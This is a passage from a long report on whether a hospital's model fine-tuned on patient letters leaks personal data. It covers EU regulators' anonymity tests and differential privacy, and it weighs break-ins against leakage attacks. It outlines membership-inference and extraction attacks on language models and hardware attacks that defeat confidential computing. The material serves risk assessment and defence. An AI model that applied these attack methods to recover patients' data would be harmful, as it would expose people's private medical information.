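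In the earlier example of a membership test, an attacker would spend $384 on 64 comparison models, which would only help them judge whose letters were probably in the training data. With a working credential for the hospital's letter folder, the attacker could read all 20,000 letters, with the names attached. Getting that credential might cost far more than $384 if the attacker had to break into a well-defended network, but almost nothing if they found it in public.

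Leakage attacks still matter even though break-ins are easy, because a leaked credential can also give an intruder access to the host's copy of the model. The intruder would find the model and the doctors' latest requests there, but none of the original letters, and could learn about the patients in those letters only by attacking the model.

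## How do regulators and data custodians decide that the remaining risk is acceptable?

European regulators ask whether anyone could realistically use the model to obtain personal data about even one person in its training set. If the chance is insignificant, the model counts as anonymous and data protection law does not apply to it. Nobody has set a numerical threshold for "insignificant", so the decision depends on the evidence the model's owner can produce, much of which comes from simulated attacks.

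Whether the model counts as personal data determines what the hospital may do with it. If it is personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for sending it to the hosting company and a contract that controls what the company does with it. A patient may also be able to demand that the hospital delete her data from the model. If the model is anonymous, the hospital could publish it.

### What makes a model anonymous

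The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation responsible for the data or by anyone else.

National regulators had no common position on how this applies to AI models, so in September 2024 the Irish authority asked for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings them together. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It can be, unless the developer designed it to provide information about people in the training data, for example by fine-tuning it to imitate one person's voice.

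Other models count as anonymous only if the chance that someone, such as the hosting company, extracts personal data directly from the parameters is insignificant. The chance that someone, such as one of the hospital's doctors, gets such data from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. The hospital therefore cannot call its model anonymous just because the doctors see only finished letters.

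The chance has to be insignificant "for any data subject". This standard is strict because most published results are averages, and Aerni and colleagues showed that a low average can hide a few records that are almost completely exposed. A hospital that reported a low average would still have to show that the chance is insignificant for the patient with the most unusual history.

Extracted information can count as personal data even if it is false. The EDPB notes that it may be inaccurate because a model infers it statistically. If the hospital's model attached the wrong diagnosis to a real patient's name, the output would still be about an identifiable person. This weakens the argument that a leak does not matter if the attacker cannot confirm it. But the EDPB does not explain how often an attacker would have to be right before the chance stopped being insignificant.

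To decide which means are reasonably likely to be used, regulators consider how unusual and precise the training records are, who can access the model, and what extra information an attacker would need. They also consider how much money and time it would take to get that information, and current and developing technology. They may therefore judge two attacks on the same model very differently. An attacker using LiRA needs the patient's whole letter, which few people have, while one attempting extraction may need only a name and a date of birth. A public model may also need more rigorous testing than one that only employees can use.

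The organisation has to back up its claim. Regulators should look at its threat model and at who tested the model, when and how. If they cannot confirm that its protective measures worked, they may find that it has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data. The EDPB (2025) said in a webinar that national regulators must take "utmost account" of the opinion, and that a specific case could lead to a binding decision by the board.

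The opinion also affects the ready-made language model the hospital built on. If that model retains personal data, the hospital should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer used it unlawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training does not affect its later use. Developers with questionable training data therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous.

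### How the French regulator tests a model

The French regulator, CNIL, has turned the opinion into a procedure in guidance it announced in July 2025. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) asks everyone who trains a model on personal data to look for signs that the model has memorised any of that data. The table applies these signs to the hospital, assuming a model with 7 billion parameters and letters averaging 500 tokens.

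| Warning sign | The hospital's model |
|---|---|
| Precise, identifying training data | Names, birth dates and phone numbers, unless software removes them |
| Rare records | Patients with unusual diseases or histories |
| Duplicates | Passages that doctors paste from one letter into the next |
| Many parameters for the amount of data | About 700 parameters for each token in the letters |
| Overfitting | Depends on the number of passes and when training stops |
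| No formal guarantee, such as differential privacy | None, unless the hospital adds one |
| Personal data used in fine-tuning | All the letters |
| Output that resembles the training data | The purpose of the model |
| Successful attacks on similar models | Several, including those on models trained on Yale's records |

The parameter count exaggerates the danger somewhat, because most of those parameters already hold what the model learned in pre-training. The model of coded records that Stibbe and colleagues found reassuring had about six codes for every parameter. Still, a single warning sign can be enough to require a simulated attack, and the hospital has most of them. The absence of warning signs would not prove a model safe.

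The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital replaces patients' names with codes in medical reports, then fine-tunes a language model on them. Simple questions extract personal data from the model's pre-training, but nothing from the reports. The hospital can then run harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are. It can also save that work by stopping, but it must then assume that an attacker could extract the reports as easily as the pre-training data, and protect the model accordingly.

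A test that extracts nothing from a sample of patients can miss others who are at risk. Suppose the hospital tries to extract the diagnoses of 300 randomly chosen patients and fails every time. If the attack worked on 1% of patients, or 200 of the 20,000, this test would still find nothing about 5% of the time. The result is therefore far from enough to show that the chance of extraction is insignificant for each patient. The hospital has all the letters, so unlike an outside tester it can run the attack on every one. Even then, the EDPB warns that withstanding known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

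The CNIL also recognises that a system can be anonymous even if the model inside it is not. The hospital might block patients' names in the output, limit queries and keep users from reaching the parameters. If simulated attacks on the whole system then failed, the doctors' use of the model could fall outside the GDPR as far as the training letters are concerned. The host's copy of the parameters would still be personal data. Contracts and access limits can make extraction less likely, but the CNIL does not accept them as a substitute for anonymising the data.

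If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the owner must consider whether this is a data breach, so the law may treat a leakage attack like a theft of files. The owner may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours and, if the risk is high, inform the people affected. The CNIL can order the owner to retrain or withdraw the model. However, an owner that tested its model properly may escape liability if the attack relied on an advance nobody could have foreseen.

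Few hospitals have staff who can run training-data leakage attacks. In June 2025 the French cybersecurity agency and two other partners joined the CNIL, France's data protection authority, in a project to build an auditing tool (CNIL, *PANAME*, 2025).

The UK kept the GDPR's main definitions after it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, assesses anonymity by considering whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. This intruder is reasonably competent and will search public sources and ask questions, but normally has no specialist skills and does not commit crimes. Such a person could question a public chatbot about a patient, but would have struggled to train dozens of comparison models. The assumption that the intruder lacks specialist skills is becoming less useful, since AI coding agents can now do much of the specialist work.

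### The contrary view from Hamburg

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) reached a different conclusion in July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* argues that language models store no personal data. If so, storing a model is not processing personal data, patients have no right to have anything deleted from it, and unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful.

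One argument is that a model splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and learns how likely each is to follow others, rather than storing the name itself. The HmbBfDI sees what the model learns as knowledge about language, unlike vehicle numbers or exam answers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person.

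A text file contains names even though it stores them one letter at a time. The test for a model is likewise whether someone can get a name and the facts attached to it back out. The EDPB takes this view because information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The Hamburg authority replies that a model, unlike encrypted text, has no key that restores all of the original. That is true, but the GDPR protects even a single diagnosis, so a model can contain personal data when only part of its training text is recoverable.

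The HmbBfDI's argument about effort is stronger. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. The HmbBfDI says that attacks on language models take expertise, may be illegal in Germany and need the original training data to confirm the results. The point about confirmation has held up well. Ahmed and colleagues later extracted most of a novel for a few dollars, however, so the point about cost has not held up, at least for famous text. The HmbBfDI also accepts that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, so its case is weakest for models like the hospital's.

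A test that ignored everyone who breaks the law would, oddly, leave out a thief who copies the model and can then attack it without limits. The EDPB instead tells regulators to consider people who were never meant to have access. The EDPB's approach is more realistic for a model on another company's servers, but the court had not ruled on language models when the Hamburg authority wrote.

Denmark's regulator took a similar view to Hamburg's in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report. But Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The disagreement matters less in practice than it may seem, because even on the Hamburg view, the GDPR covers the training itself, the notes that doctors send to the model and any personal data in its answers. The main difference for the hospital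 would be whether the law also covers the copy of the parameters at the hosting company.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The most relevant court ruling, from September 2025, concerned an EU agency that had collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The agency passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) reports that such data are not always personal data for everyone. They may be personal for the agency, which can link them to people, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to do so.

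The case involved written comments under a parallel law for EU institutions, so it does not settle the status of AI models. If courts apply the same reasoning to them, the hospital's model could be personal data for the hospital but not for the host. That would help the host only if it had no realistic way to extract patients' data, which is hard to argue when it holds the parameters and sees the doctors' requests.

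The Court of Justice of the EU also decided that the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the agency itself could identify them, regardless of whether Deloitte could. By analogy, the hospital might have to tell patients about the hosting company even if the company could learn nothing about them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed going further by writing into the GDPR that information is not necessarily personal data just because somebody could use it to identify a person. Regulators objected that this would narrow the law. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wanted a definition to "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

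The member states agreed with them. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that it keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position, so the legal test remained the same.

An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), accepts that a model may retain personal data, which is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg view. It would create an exception for sensitive data, such as health records, that end up in a model despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. A developer who found such data would have to remove them or, if that meant rebuilding the model, stop them from reaching anyone. The hospital could not use this exception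 because it trains on health records deliberately.

### Checks before a model leaves a secure setting

Some data custodians had to make release decisions before regulators offered much guidance. A trusted research environment is a secure computer system in which approved researchers analyse health or official records. According to DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models*, the records have had direct identifiers removed, and nothing can leave until staff have checked it for personal information, a step called disclosure control.

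Staff developed their output-checking rules for tables and graphs. When a researcher asks to take out a table of diagnoses by town, staff can see that one cell describes only two patients and refuse the request. They cannot inspect a model file with several million parameters in the same way. Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues found in *Machine learning models disclosure from trusted research environments (TRE), challenges and opportunities* that the existing rules did not satisfactorily cover trained models.

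*GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022), produced by a British project, made recommendations for checking models before release. Its co-authors included Domingo-Ferrer, who later became a leading sceptic about these attacks. GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) reports that the team also developed tools and methods and consulted members of the public. SACRO-ML, a free software package that grew out of this work, now automates many of the checks.

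Staff can reject some models without simulating any attack. A nearest-neighbour model predicts by comparing each new patient with the old ones, so it must store the old patients' records, and releasing the model would release them too. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 80 and whether they have diabetes, and stores a result for each final group. If a group contains one patient, the stored result is that patient's own. Staff who refuse to release table cells with fewer than ten patients can apply the same limit to these groups.

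Neural networks and other complex models need to be tested with simulated attacks. The researcher hands over the model, its training records and similar records the model has never seen. Staff can then run membership inference attacks, including LiRA, and count how many records of each kind the attacks flag as training data. SACRO-ML also includes attribute inference, in which the attacker knows most of a patient's record and uses the model to guess a missing item. Correct guesses matter only if the attack does clearly better on patients in the training data than on others.

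These tests favour the attacker, because staff know exactly who was in the training data and can use that knowledge to tune the attack. If the attack still fails, that is fairly good evidence that an outsider using the same method would fail too. But an attack that succeeds for staff may not work for an outsider who lacks comparable information, so staff who reject every model on which it succeeds will reject some that would have been safe in practice.

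If a model fails the test, the researcher can train a simpler one, merge the small groups or stop training earlier, then submit the new version. Staff could also keep the model inside the environment and let approved users send it queries, which avoids releasing the parameters.

Regulators and data custodians have no agreed threshold for acceptable risk. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes many unresolved issues and says that checking models is a specialist activity, although managers need to understand the basic risks. The work continues as RELEASE-AI, a framework that appears in *GRAIMATTER guidelines and resources for AI model access* with two posters from 2025. No public figures seem to exist on how many models staff have approved or refused, so it is hard to judge whether staff are too strict.

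### Is the caution excessive?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that model owners give up accuracy to defend against a weak threat, and their argument also applies to regulators. If the law treats releasing a model like releasing its training data, hospitals will produce worse models, or none, to prevent attacks that hardly anyone could carry out. The regulator's warning about the Swedish heart failure project may already have had this effect.

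The EDPB requires a separate judgement for each model, takes the attacker's costs into account and prescribes no particular protection, so the legal wording does not support the strongest version of this complaint. The retest of LiRA also showed that not every protection reduces accuracy. But differential privacy is more likely to do so, and the EDPB names it as an example of the techniques that regulators should look for.

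A hospital can also avoid the problem by accepting that its model is personal data. The GDPR allows organisations to share personal data under suitable conditions, as hospitals already do with laboratories and software suppliers. The hospital could then keep its most accurate model and protect the host's copy as it protects its letters. It would have to prove anonymity only to publish the model or otherwise treat it as outside the GDPR.

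The critics have a stronger case against the standard of proof. An owner who wants to publish a model must show that the chance of a leak is insignificant for every patient, and no set of tests can rule out an attack that nobody has invented yet. Taken literally, this standard could keep a harmless model private for ever. The law also sets no threshold like the 95% precision that the *Critical Review* proposes, so an owner cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

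Those who favour caution reply that nobody can recall a published model and that attacks keep improving. The law partly reflects this by requiring regulators to consider technological developments as well as current technology. The CNIL also wants owners to repeat their analysis regularly, but if a repeat test finds that a published model leaks data, the hospital cannot undo the release.

The legal test covers what is reasonably likely, not everything that may one day be possible. When the CNIL discusses attacks on a working system, it looks no further than the near future, but disclosing an HIV diagnosis made at age 30 could harm the patient for another 50 years. A model can therefore pass the legal test today and still expose that patient within her lifetime. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before publishing a model than before sending it to a single host under contract.

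## How should an organisation weigh the risks before it sends a model to an outside provider?

An organisation should first consider what data the provider will hold. At the hospital, the doctors' requests probably put more patient information at risk than the model does, because an intruder can read the requests directly but would have to attack the model to extract anything from it. The model becomes the greater risk if the hospital publishes it, or if attackers learn to recover a large share of the letters from a stolen copy.

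### Three arrangements

The hospital could send only the model, for example to a company that measures its speed on invented patients. It could send the model and the 20,000 letters, so that a provider can fine-tune it further. Or its doctors could send live requests, each with notes about a real patient.

| What the provider receives | What an intruder there could take | What the intruder must still do |
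|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The parameters | Attack the model, with no original letters to check the results against |
| The model and the training letters | All 20,000 letters | Nothing |
| Live requests | Notes that arrive during the intrusion, and any that the provider has stored | Nothing |

The hospital's plan combines the first arrangement with the third. The hosting company receives the model once and then a steady stream of notes. The company's staff could take both without breaking in. Once the model is in use, the doctors, or anyone with a stolen login, can also query it.

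### The hospital's expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of an event in a given year multiplied by the number of patients it would expose. Suppose a breach would expose all 20,000 letters and a leakage attack would recover 20. The attack would have to be 1,000 times as likely as the breach to cause the same expected loss. If the chance of a breach is 2% a year, attackers would have to succeed 20 times a year, exposing 20 new patients each time.

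This comparison treats the breach and the attack as separate events. If the host holds only the model, a thief has to break in first and then attack the stolen parameters, so the probabilities multiply:

expected loss through the model = b × a × r

Here b is the yearly chance of a break-in, a is the chance that the intruder takes the model and attacks it successfully, and r is the number of letters recovered. Nobody knows these values for a real host. If b is 2%, a is 10% and r is 20, the hospital has a one in 500 chance each year of losing about 20 letters, which is an expected loss of 0.04 letters a year.

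An intruder can read live requests without a second step. One who stayed for 18 days, as the intruder at Phala did, could read notes on about 1,000 patients. With the same 2% chance of a break-in, the expected loss is 20 patients a year, or 500 times as much. If the host also held the training letters, they would add another 400 to the expected loss.

The value of b does not affect this ranking, because both cases begin with the same break-in. The requests are the larger risk as long as a × r, the number of letters an average intruder would recover from the model, is less than 1,000.

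| Change to the assumptions | Patients exposed through requests, per year | Letters exposed through the model, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.04 |
| The host stores a year of requests | 400 | 0.04 |
| The host stops the intruder after one day | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| The provider only tests the model on invented patients | 0 | 0.04 |
| Every intruder attacks the model and recovers a quarter of the letters | 20 | 100 |
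| The hospital also publishes the model, and each year someone has a 50% chance of recovering 200 letters | 20 | 100 |

Current attacks fall well short of recovering a quarter of the letters from a model like this. Meng and colleagues recovered about a quarter of the missing details in court judgments, but they already had the rest of each text. The last row is more plausible. Its 200 letters are 1% of the total, which is about the share of images that Aerni and colleagues found highly exposed, and an attacker can target a published model without breaking in.

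These figures treat every exposure as equally harmful. A complete note with a name on it is usually worse than a probable diagnosis. But if the training letters came from an HIV clinic and the requests from an ordinary ward, the hospital might consider a leaked letter 50 times as harmful as a leaked note. The model would then be the larger risk once an average intruder could recover more than 20 letters. Even proving that a patient's letter was in the training data would count as an exposure, because it would link the patient to the clinic.

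A thief can keep the model and wait for better attacks, so the hospital should set a to the chance that anyone succeeds while the information is still sensitive, which may be for decades.

### Cleaning the letters before training

The hospital can protect the letters most easily before it trains the model, by deleting details the model does not need and limiting how often the rest recur. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how much repetition affects leakage. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on data with planted email addresses and phone numbers, then gave each model the text just before a planted detail and checked whether it produced the detail.

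In one experiment, researchers planted the same 50 details at different frequencies in the training data of Gemma 2. The model reproduced none of them when they appeared once, 36% when they appeared five times and 90% when they appeared ten times. Other models needed more repetition. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 reproduced almost no details that appeared ten times, but 62% of those that appeared 50 times. All the models went through the data three times, so if a hospital made ten passes, details that appeared less often might also leak.

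Removing duplicate letters would not solve this, because a patient admitted ten times has ten different letters, all with the same phone number. The hospital would have to delete the phone number itself or limit how many letters it uses per patient. Deleting names and phone numbers should have little effect on the model's accuracy, since a doctor's request supplies the current ones. But software will miss some of them, and the patient's medical history has to stay in the letters because the model learns from it.

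After training, the hospital should try to extract the details directly rather than rely on membership scores. Noor and colleagues used a recent membership test to predict which planted details a model would reproduce. The test scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, while a simple score based on loss reached 0.69.

### The guarantee in differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, including to attackers who use methods that nobody has invented yet. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

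P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

No outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

Hafner and Sun (2024), in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models*, explain how this limits membership inference. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to flag a certain letter as training data. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

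TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The table applies this to an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1%, assuming δ is small enough to ignore. The last column gives the highest possible precision if one in 100 people tested is a member.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% | 60% |
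| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | 91% |

An ε of 1 would make a flag nearly useless to the attacker, even for the patient with the rarest disease, but an ε of 8 guarantees almost no protection.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the hospital counts each letter as a record and a patient has six letters, that patient's effective ε is six times as high. An ε of 1 becomes 6, and e^ε rises from 2.7 to 403. The hospital should treat all of a patient's letters as one record, which requires adding more noise.

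Developers usually add that noise during training. They limit the size of each example's gradient, which is called clipping, and then add random noise to the sum of the batch's gradients. Clipping alone is unreliable. In tests by Noor and colleagues, it reduced extraction from a Llama model from 64% to almost nothing for details that appeared ten times, but the clipped model reproduced every detail that appeared 50 times. With both clipping and noise, at an ε of 5, the four models reproduced none of the details in 9,600 attempts.

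### Why a large ε may still stop real attackers

The result at an ε of 5 is much better than the guarantee, and Noor and colleagues extracted nothing at an ε of 8 either. This is mainly because the guarantee covers a far stronger attacker than a hospital is likely to face. That attacker knows every record except the target and, as Hafner and Sun point out, sees every gradient during training.

Lowy, Li and colleagues, in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, considered an attacker who knows less than the standard guarantee assumes, only that the training data are a random half of some larger group, such as a hospital's patients. In one example with an ε of 10, the standard guarantee would allow an attacker to guess correctly whether a record was in the training data more than 99.9% of the time, but the less informed attacker could be right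 at most 53% of the time. The example had only six records and used a much simpler method than neural network training, so it illustrates why a large ε can still protect data but can't be used to predict how well a language model would resist these attacks.

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested language models fine-tuned with an ε of 8. Attackers with a comparison model trained on similar private data reached an average AUC of 0.73 to 0.78, while those who had only the public starting model reached 0.51 to 0.55, close to guessing. Someone with an old backup of the hospital's letters could train such a comparison model, but most thieves would have only the public one.

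Marek and colleagues recommend a very strict ε, below 0.1, but some of their figures seem too high. At an ε of 0.1 and a negligible δ, no attack should have an expected AUC above about 0.525, yet their stronger attacker averaged 0.61 to 0.64. Something other than leakage from the private records may have helped the attacker, such as a difference between the texts used in training and those that were not. The same problem could have inflated the figures for an ε of 8.

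A loose setting is therefore reasonable against an outsider who knows little about the letters, but not if the supplier of the starting model may have tampered with it.

### The price in accuracy

The closest test to the hospital's case suggests that differential privacy can make a model much less accurate and much slower to train. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters to assign diagnostic codes to discharge summaries, using 44,778 summaries from intensive care patients. They scored the models from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong codes. The score was 0.52 without differential privacy, while the best private method scored 0.33 at an ε of 6 and 0.26 at an ε of 2. Training took 3 hours without differential privacy and up to 49 hours with it.

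In exchange, the AUC of their membership test fell from 0.565 to about 0.5. That looks like a poor trade-off, since the attack barely worked against the unprotected model. But the attack was fairly simple, and an average doesn't show much about the risk to the most exposed patients.

Training with differential privacy can also make a model state more falsehoods, and an invented allergy in a discharge letter could do more harm than a leak that may never happen. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained on recent Wikipedia articles wrote its own versions from their titles. For articles about AI, the real article supported 37.7% of the model's claims without differential privacy and 31.6% with it, at an ε of 8. For science articles, the share fell from 56.1% to 53.5%.

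*PrivMedChat* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a medical chatbot trained at an ε between 1 and 7. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 37 before fine-tuning, 20 after ordinary fine-tuning and 24 to 25 after private fine-tuning. However, Ramesh and colleagues found that private models often had better perplexity than ordinary ones and still made more false claims. The hospital should therefore have doctors check the drafts for errors before it accepts a private model.

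Google has gone further and used differential privacy throughout pre-training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a model with 1 billion parameters and an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation. On a general-knowledge quiz, the model scored 11%, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6% for GPT-2, from 2019. They judge VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

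VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers Google's training data, not anything a customer adds later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without differential privacy, it reproduced 46% of the details that appeared 50 times. A hospital that started from VaultGemma would still have to protect its own letters.

### Access, outputs and contracts

Other protections leave the model's training unchanged and restrict who can reach it, what it can return or how long the host keeps data.

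| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outputs | Mass querying, and drafts that contain other patients' names or numbers | Anyone who holds the parameters | Some blocked drafts that were harmless |
| Access control | Outsiders with old, shared or stolen credentials | Authorised staff who misuse their access | Staff time, and slower logins |
| Contract and retention terms | Storage, staff review and forwarding that an honest host would otherwise allow | Intruders, mistakes and a host that breaks its word | Negotiation, checks and perhaps a higher price |
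| Self-hosting | Everything that depends on the host | Weaknesses in the hospital's own systems | A server and people to maintain it |

Output limits can be quite precise here, because a draft should contain only the current patient's details. A filter could block any name, phone number or date of birth that is not in the doctor's request. It would not catch a diagnosis that the model had memorised from another patient's letter.

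The most useful access control is to keep the model and the letters under separate credentials, because anyone who steals a password that opens both will take the letters. Temporary credentials also help. Many of the published keys that Truffle Security found would have expired before anyone tried them if they had been temporary.

Retention terms greatly affect the expected loss, which is 20 times as high if the host stores a year of requests. The contract should cover backups, logs and subcontractors, and require the host to delete every copy of the model when the work ends. It should also let the hospital plant canaries, because a customer can't otherwise tell whether a host keeps its promise.

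### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in a server's memory while a program uses it. It is meant to protect the model and the doctors' requests even from the company that runs the server. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report of which software it has started. The hospital would release the key to its model only after checking this report.

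How much confidential computing slows a model depends on the equipment and how well engineers tune it. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that a server produced 18 to 21% more text with the protection off than with it on. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report performance losses of 1 to 3% on newer chips after careful tuning, but 30 to 40% with some standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and did not test whether the protection works.

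The slowdown would hardly matter to the hospital, which writes about 55 letters a day, or 27,500 tokens at 500 tokens each. The protected server that Wang and colleagues tested produced 1,239 tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model, so at full load it could write a day's letters in about 22 seconds. Keeping a server ready all year would be the larger expense, at about $26,000 if the server costs $3 an hour.

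The protection has serious known weaknesses. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues connected a device between a server's processor and its memory. They built it for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. The memory encryption always produced the same output for the same data at the same address, so they could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. With a stolen Intel key, they signed false attestations. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running programs with no protection.

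A newer device, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), needs only $159 of parts. It makes a server's memory ignore some of the data the processor sends, so the processor later reads old contents as if they were current. On Intel servers, the researchers used this to read a protected program's memory and forge an attestation. An attacker needs control of the server's main software and brief physical access, once, to install the device. The paper lists data-centre staff, tampering during delivery and government orders as possible routes to that physical access.

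AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for TEE.fail, because AMD does not design this protection to withstand physical attacks. Customers therefore have to trust whoever controls the building, usually the host or its landlord.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that uses only software to get past the protection on AMD servers, so the attacker does not need physical access. The attacker must control both the hypervisor, which runs the server's virtual machines, and the BIOS, which starts the server. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor tested, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). AMD planned to give server makers a further fix in December 2026, so a customer should ask whether its host has installed it.

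SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can let a customer complete attestation with a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a remote intruder or a curious employee than against a determined host. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not stop a doctor from extracting text through ordinary queries. It is worth having when the host is broadly trustworthy but might be broken into, which is probably the most common case.

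### Self-hosting

If the hospital ran the model itself, nobody outside would hold the parameters or see the requests. A model of 7 billion parameters fits on one graphics card, so the hospital would not need a large machine.

Self-hosting adds little risk of a leakage attack, because an intruder in the hospital's systems could probably take the letters themselves. The main danger is that the new server gives intruders a way in. If the hospital rarely updates its software, the server could expose the full patient records, which are far more than the outside host would have held. Self-hosting is the better choice only if the hospital can maintain the server at least as carefully as the rest of its network.

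### What to fix first

On the original assumptions, halving the chance of a break-in at the host would protect about 10 patients a year, while making the model completely leak-proof would protect 0.04. Better operational security also protects the letters that never leave the hospital, without making the drafts less accurate. The evidence on actual attacks also supports putting operational security first, since researchers have documented break-ins at AI providers but no leakage attack by a criminal.

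For the planned arrangement, the hospital should put most of its effort into credentials, retention and the choice of host. It could leave out differential privacy unless its own extraction tests found a serious problem that cleaning the letters could not solve.

The hospital should make one exception and clean the letters first, even though the expected saving is small. Cleaning them costs little before training, but removing a phone number afterwards means training the model again, whereas the hospital can change a password at any time.

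Publishing the model reverses the order, because access control and contracts cannot restrict people who may download it freely. Google's release of VaultGemma is one of the few such decisions with a detailed public account. Google trained the model with differential privacy, published the value of ε and the unit it covers, tested for memorisation and then let anyone download the parameters.

Some companies that process live data evidently accept protection that would stop most attackers but not the strongest. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp uses confidential computing, and SC Media lists it among the systems vulnerable to the diversion attack. Lowy and colleagues note that companies, including Apple, often use differential privacy with an ε of 7 or more, where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless.

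Leakage also deserves priority when the provider receives no live requests, since the model is then the only thing it can lose. The same is true when the model will outlast the letters. If the hospital deletes its letters after ten years but the provider keeps an old copy of the model, that copy would be the only remaining source of whatever it had memorised.
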